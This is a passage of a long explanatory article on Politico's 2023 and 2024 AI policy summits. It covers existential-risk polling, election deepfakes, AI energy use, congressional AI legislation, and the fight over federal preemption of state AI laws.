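Although much of the programme was about competition, attendees said in an audience poll that they were more worried about existential risk (the danger that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) than about global competition. Politico reported the result in half a sentence and does not appear to have published the question, the options or the numbers.

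Without them it is hard to say how worried people were. If they had to pick one concern from a list of five, existential risk could have beaten competition by 25% to 20%, with most of the room choosing something else. Some may have used "existential" loosely, to mean very serious. The format of a question can also affect the result. When a speaker asked the audience at the TED conference that April whether AI excited them, most people raised their hands, and most raised them again when asked whether it scared them, according to Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023). A question that allowed only one answer would not have shown that people felt both.

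The people in the room had also chosen to be there, and had a free Wednesday afternoon in Washington and an interest in technology policy. A larger turnout would not have made them representative of Washington, let alone the country. The poll can still show that worry about existential risk had reached a mainstream policy audience, at an event whose invitation was mainly about American competitiveness.

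A self-selected audience can still be worth surveying properly. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people the same questions before and after a Harvard event about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They matched the before and after answers of 89 participants to measure whether the event changed their minds. Soares co-wrote the book, so he was not a neutral surveyor.

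Better surveys of the general public were available in 2023. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Fortune (2023) discussed in May, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten humanity. But according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), people worried more about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics when surveys listed them alongside AI, and fewer than 1% called AI the most important political issue. Many Americans apparently believed AI was a danger but gave it little priority.

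Senator Todd Young said Americans should be more concerned about automated weapons than about AI entertainment in apps. In May a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee had complained in Politico's *AI vs. Nukes* (2023) that the Pentagon had not "done much of anything" about the future risks of military AI. However, the Pentagon had just updated its directive on autonomous weapons, and officials liked to say that there would always be a "human in the loop". The directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can allow a weapon to select and attack a target without a person approving each shot. In Politico's account, Young did not say where the limit should be. The next guest on the agenda was Luckey, whose company builds autonomous weapons.

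Few of the people best placed to discuss existential risk were on Politico's list of speakers. The seven companies that made the first voluntary commitments in July included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, but only Google had a speaker on the list, Tom Lue, general counsel and head of governance at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. IBM, Salesforce and Scale AI, which had joined the commitments in September, also had speakers listed. Two weeks earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Meta, Google and Nvidia had attended the Senate's first AI Insight Forum (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Host First "AI Insight Forum" with Tech Leaders*, 2023).

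No one on the list came from an organisation that researches AI safety. The closest was Elham Tabassi of NIST, who had led work on the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risks. In May, Representative Ted Lieu had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He, Lue and Tabassi had only half an hour for their panel on trust in AI.

### AI's electricity use

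The climate panel, "Can AI Save the Earth?", also discussed AI's possible harm to the environment. David Sandalow of Columbia University, a former energy official, called the data on AI's energy use "really poor". The R Street Institute (2023) cited estimates that data centres used 2% to 3% of electricity, both in the United States and worldwide. But data centres also do work unrelated to AI, such as storing email and streaming films, and AI companies withheld much of the information about their own consumption, as a researcher explained on *How much energy does AI use?*, a Politico podcast episode.

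AI's electricity use is still easy to confuse with that of all data centres. Vanderbilt Law reported that a speaker at a 2025 symposium expected AI's share of American electricity demand to grow from 4.5% in 2023 to as much as 12% by 2028. Those figures closely match a national laboratory's estimate for all data centres, and AI accounted for only part of that demand.

The International Energy Agency has since produced better totals, estimating that data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In November 2026 it projected that this would reach about 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase. That was slightly above the roughly 945 it had projected in April 2025. The agency can estimate the total from equipment sales and electricity records, but estimates of how much a particular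 company's models use still depend largely on what the company discloses.

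## The 2024 edition: election threats and AI law in pieces

In May 2024, four months before that year's summit, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group (Senators Schumer, Rounds, Young and Heinrich) published a roadmap with its conclusions from the nine AI Insight Forums it had held with more than 150 experts. The roadmap left the drafting of laws to the Senate's committees and mostly encouraged them to "consider" or "explore" legislation. The senators were more definite about spending, calling for at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence as soon as possible. They also asked the committees to work out when the law should require developers to test a model before release, much the same question that supporters and opponents of model licensing had argued about in 2023.

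The roadmap's two-paragraph chapter on elections encouraged AI companies to develop watermarks for AI-generated election material and to have protections in place before the vote. The Senate Rules Committee went further that same week and approved three bills, including a ban on deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates, but none became law. On the day of the summit, Robertson quoted Heinrich as saying he would "love to see something on the floor" but wasn't sure it would happen. Schumer wrote to Politico that the work could continue after the election. A week earlier, Representative Ted Lieu had suggested to Axios (2024) that AI bills would be hard to pass in the House too. Meanwhile, nineteen states had passed their own laws on AI in elections, according to the watchdog group Public Citizen.

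### The speakers

Politico published its fullest advance list of guests the day before the summit, in *Cyber is in the air (all week)* (Gedeon, 2024). The list had nine names, and news coverage or Politico's own recordings confirm that eight of them spoke. Lael Brainard, who was not on the list, also spoke.

| Speaker | Position in September 2024 | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Alejandro Mayorkas | Secretary of homeland security | Foreign disinformation, political violence |
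| Lisa Monaco | Deputy attorney general | Foreign influence, threats to officials |
| Cait Conley | Senior adviser at the cybersecurity agency CISA | Election security |
| Lael Brainard | Director of the National Economic Council | AI at work |
| Arati Prabhakar | Director of the White House science office | Public computing for research |
| Mike Rounds | Republican senator, South Dakota | AI provisions in other bills |
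| Jay Obernolte | Republican representative, California | The House task force on AI |
| Michael Kratsios | Managing director, Scale AI | National AI models and China |
| Frank McCourt | Property billionaire | Buying TikTok |

The ninth name on Gedeon's list was Lindsey Schuh Cortes, chief executive of the political data company TargetSmart. *5 questions for Babak Hodjat* (Robertson, 2024) had also advertised company executives and a panel of TikTok influencers. Press accounts of the day mention neither Schuh Cortes nor the panel.

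Five of the nine confirmed speakers worked for the Biden administration, which had four months left in office. Kratsios was the only one from an AI company, Scale AI, which mainly supplied data to the companies that build the largest models.

McCourt wanted to buy TikTok, whose Chinese owner faced a law forcing it to sell the app or accept a ban. He said the app's 170 million American users could move to a new kind of internet in which users own their data, according to POLITICO's *Frank McCourt lays out a vision for an American-owned TikTok*. The courts upheld the law, but a group led by other investors, including the software company Oracle, took over the American business in January 2026.

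### Three officials on AI and the election

Security officials had been warning about AI and the election for months. Tucker (2024) reported in May that they had told senators to expect foreign adversaries to use AI to spread disinformation and mislead voters. At the summit, Mayorkas said his department was watching for AI in disinformation from "adverse nation states", which he did not name.

In USAGM's *Experts say voters should feel confident in US elections this year* (2024), a Voice of America report, Monaco described a field with more participants than before, "acting more aggressively in a more polarized environment" and doing more with AI. *Welcome to the global 'AI sovereignty' race* (Mui, 2024) reported that she called AI "the ultimate double-edged sword" because it lowers the barrier to entry for malicious actors. The Justice Department had some evidence for this. In a speech that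 August, covered by MeriTalk, Monaco had described how the department seized internet domains behind a Russian-backed network of AI-enhanced fake social media accounts.

But the department's largest recent case did not depend on AI. In early September, the department charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with channelling nearly $10 million to an American company that published material favourable to Moscow. The company spent much of the money on popular human commentators.

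Conley was the most measured of the three. She said AI could "supercharge" old propaganda tactics and worsen existing risks, including disinformation and malicious software, but would not introduce "fundamentally new risks". She called the threats to the election the most complex yet, but thought voters should feel confident because the government and local officials had put so much into protecting election systems.

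Much of the general press coverage was about physical danger. Two days before the summit, a gunman had waited near Donald Trump's golf course in Florida in an apparent assassination attempt. *US dealing with 'heightened threat environment'* (Barr, 2024) quoted Mayorkas on people "radicalized to violence" by hatred, anti-government feeling and personal grievances spread online. Monaco said threats against public officials, including election workers, came weekly and sometimes daily. The FBI and the Postal Service were investigating suspicious packages sent to election workers in at least 12 states. In the published accounts, neither Mayorkas nor Monaco blamed AI for any of this.

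### Was Conley right?

Six days after the summit, officials from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave reporters a similar assessment, saying AI was speeding up foreign influence operations but had not yet transformed them. The Washington Times reported on Iran's and Russia's use of AI in campaigns aimed at American voters.

The best-known AI fake of the campaign had come in January, when thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in a cloned Biden voice urging them not to vote in the state's primary. The man who made the recording told NBC News it took less than twenty minutes and cost a dollar. Calls that try to keep people from voting long predate AI, but a convincing imitation of the president used to require a skilled impressionist. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million, and a New Hampshire jury later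 acquitted him of criminal charges.

In late October a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Trump. Local officials exposed it as fake within hours. The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence attributed it to Russian influence actors, who had staged the scene with a person and some paper.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases from around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some campaigns, for instance, were translating a candidate's speech. For the deceptive half, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that someone could have made similar material without AI at modest cost, using actors, ordinary editing or a misleading caption. Their cases came from a list compiled by journalists, so fakes that circulated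 only in private messages were probably missing.

After the vote, CISA's director said the agency had no evidence of malicious activity that materially affected election infrastructure. That statement applies to voting machines and voter rolls, not to whether a fake video changed anyone's mind, which is much harder to measure.

All of this fits Conley's forecast, but the forecast was so cautious that few outcomes could have contradicted it. Even a very damaging deepfake would have counted as a worse form of disinformation. Something like an AI system breaking into county election offices without human direction would have clearly contradicted it, and no such case came to light. Her forecast covered only the 2024 election. Officials have had fewer people to study later elections, because in February 2025 the Trump administration put CISA's election security staff on leave and disbanded the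 FBI's task force on foreign influence.

### AI in every bill

Rounds told Politico's Brendan Bordelon that AI legislation would be "embedded in almost every single piece of legislation" that passed Congress in the coming years. He mentioned defence, homeland security, appropriations, health care and "eventually" a farm bill. He was speaking partly about his own work, since ML Strategies' newsletter *AI* had reported on five AI bills from him less than two weeks earlier.

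The forecast has held up best in defence. The annual defence laws of December 2024 and December 2025 both contained AI provisions. The second required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AI systems more advanced than any in existence, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental work. This made some progress on one of the Senate roadmap's more speculative requests, that committees define AGI and estimate its likelihood and risks.

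Appropriations took longer. In March 2025 Congress gave up on writing full spending bills for that year and mostly extended the previous year's funding, which left little room for new instructions on AI. The 2026 bills included some, such as the cap on funding for CAISI, the government's AI standards centre. The July 2025 tax and spending law gave the Energy Department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI models.

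The farm bill did not arrive on time. Congress extended the 2018 farm law in December 2024 and again in November 2025.

AI also appeared in areas Rounds had not mentioned. The 2025 law on stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the dollar, required the Treasury to ask how banks could use AI to detect money laundering. But two prominent laws from January 2025, on Social Security benefits for public employees and on detaining immigrants accused of theft, did not mention AI. Rounds exaggerated when he said "almost every", but AI did become a routine part of big bills. His prediction was more accurate than Young's forecast of a narrow AI law a year earlier, partly because a clause that funds or studies AI is much easier to pass than one that restricts a company.

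Obernolte also expected Congress to work in pieces, but through separate AI bills. He told the audience not to expect "one, 3,000-page AI bill" like the European Union's, and said regulation would take a few bills over the next ten years, according to MeriTalk. (The EU's AI Act is 144 pages long in the official journal.) His task force was considering 13 bills that he thought could become law by the end of the year.

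He put the CREATE AI Act first. It would have made permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers and teachers free access to computing power, data and AI models. Prabhakar also argued for it on stage, saying that the surge in AI was coming largely from a few big companies and that "by itself, it's not going to get us where we need to go". University researchers often cannot afford the computing needed to check a company's claims or to study problems with no commercial market. The House Science Committee had approved $2.6 billion for the programme the week before, but the bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

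Obernolte kept his promise about the task force's report. He wanted to finish it by the end of the year with the approval of every member, the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader. The task force delivered it to both leaders on 17 December (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024). Requiring unanimity gives every member a veto, which helps explain why the task force could agree on general principles more easily than on binding rules.

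### "Worker voice"

Brainard, Biden's chief economic adviser, said the Labor Department had worked with unions and businesses on ten best practices for using AI at work. She said one of the most important was "worker voice", a systematic way for employees to influence how their employer uses AI. For example, a warehouse might consult its staff before installing software that sets their pace. Brainard added that worker voice had become an important part of some labour contracts.

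The department had published eight principles in May 2024, and it issued fuller guidance on them in October. Topics included human oversight, the use of workers' data and help for people whose jobs AI changes or eliminates. Employers could ignore the principles without penalty. The guidance came out of Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked. The new administration's AI Action Plan focused on training workers and studying AI's effects on jobs.

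The union contracts lasted longer. Hollywood writers had ended a strike on the day of Politico's 2023 summit, with an agreement that studios could not require them to use AI. Two weeks after Brainard spoke, dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike over pay and automation, and their next contract limited the use of automated equipment. A union can enforce a contract whoever is president, but only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union.

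By December 2025 Brainard was worried about a different effect on jobs, and argued that the AI boom could help explain why the economy was growing without adding many of them (Brainard, 2025). AI companies' demand for capital makes borrowing more expensive for everyone else, so businesses in other industries invest less. Workplace consultation can do little about this, because the people affected include those a company never hires.

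### China, and little on model safety

Kratsios raised China in a discussion of "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should have some control over its own AI. He said the easiest step was to adapt a model to a country's language, culture and traditions. If American companies did not help, he warned, Chinese companies would gladly do it and then supply the computing equipment. A government that has built its services on one supplier's models and chips will find it expensive to switch. Kratsios had a commercial interest in the argument, since Scale AI could expect business from such projects. In July 2025, when Kratsios was running the White House science office, Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI, including chips, models and applications.

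Published accounts of the 2024 summit contain no remarks on existential risk, though the 2023 audience had ranked it above global competition in a poll. The reported remark closest to model safety was Obernolte's call to fund testing and evaluation standards at NIST. Speakers may have discussed these subjects in sessions that reporters did not cover, or after Robertson sent out his newsletter, which was the broadest account of the day.

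Politicians were still discussing catastrophic risks from AI. The Senate roadmap mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" and proposed a framework for deciding when an AI system would be dangerous enough in an adversary's hands to classify as secret. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom had yet to sign or veto SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He vetoed it on 29 September, twelve days after the summit.

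### The states and preemption

On the evening of the summit, Newsom signed three bills on election deepfakes. The first let courts stop people from distributing intentionally deceptive political content, the second required large platforms to remove deceptive deepfakes, and the third required disclaimers on political advertisements made with AI. Politico released its live interview with Obernolte that week under the title *Sorry, California. DC will set the AI agenda*.

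The maker of a parody video that cloned the voice of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, challenged California's laws in federal court. On 2 October a judge blocked most of the first law because it probably violated the right to free speech, and in August 2025 the court struck down both that law and the one on platforms. The number of states with laws on election deepfakes still rose from 19 to 28 by late 2025.

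In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, with some exceptions. Technology companies argued that conflicting state rules would slow innovation, according to *The Hill Republican who could get a deal on AI*. Complying with different rules is a real cost for a small company that sells the same product in fifty states. But the moratorium would not have replaced the state rules with federal ones, and many governors and attorneys general from both parties objected. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, negotiated a five-year version, but the deal failed. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

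At Politico's 2025 summit on 16 September, Cruz suggested that a ten-year moratorium was still possible, according to Akin Gump. White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan said the administration did not want California setting AI rules for the whole country, and FCC chairman Brendan Carr also criticised the state's rules. The three Republicans presented state regulation as a threat to national policy and to the race with China. But Cruz supported some technology regulation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, which covers his appearances at the Axios and Politico summits, quotes him promoting a federal ban on social media accounts for children under 13.

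Two days later, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on the "Californication" of AI policy. Representative Darrell Issa, a California Republican, put Politico's article about the Trump adviser's remark into the record, according to House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *AI at a Crossroads*. In *Californication of AI* (2025), Newsom's office called the hearing ridiculous and told Cruz to "be quiet". The office mainly argued that California had become the centre of the AI industry while protecting public safety. California's position is some evidence that state rules had not driven the industry away, but most of the state's AI rules were too new in 2025 to have had much effect.

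On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to the bill he had vetoed. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law that December, so the two largest Democratic states regulated the most advanced models before Congress did.

Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the defence bill at the end of 2025, the method Rounds had predicted for AI legislation generally, but they did not have the votes. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also used the order to threaten to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed courts or Congress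 to override those laws.

In February 2026 Route Fifty reported that Obernolte thought a moratorium had never been a "long-term solution". His June draft would cut the House's ten years of preemption to three and, in exchange, give the states federal rules that large developers must follow. The draft had not become law by mid-September. Without a federal statute, a company that objects to a state's AI law has to comply with it or challenge it in court.
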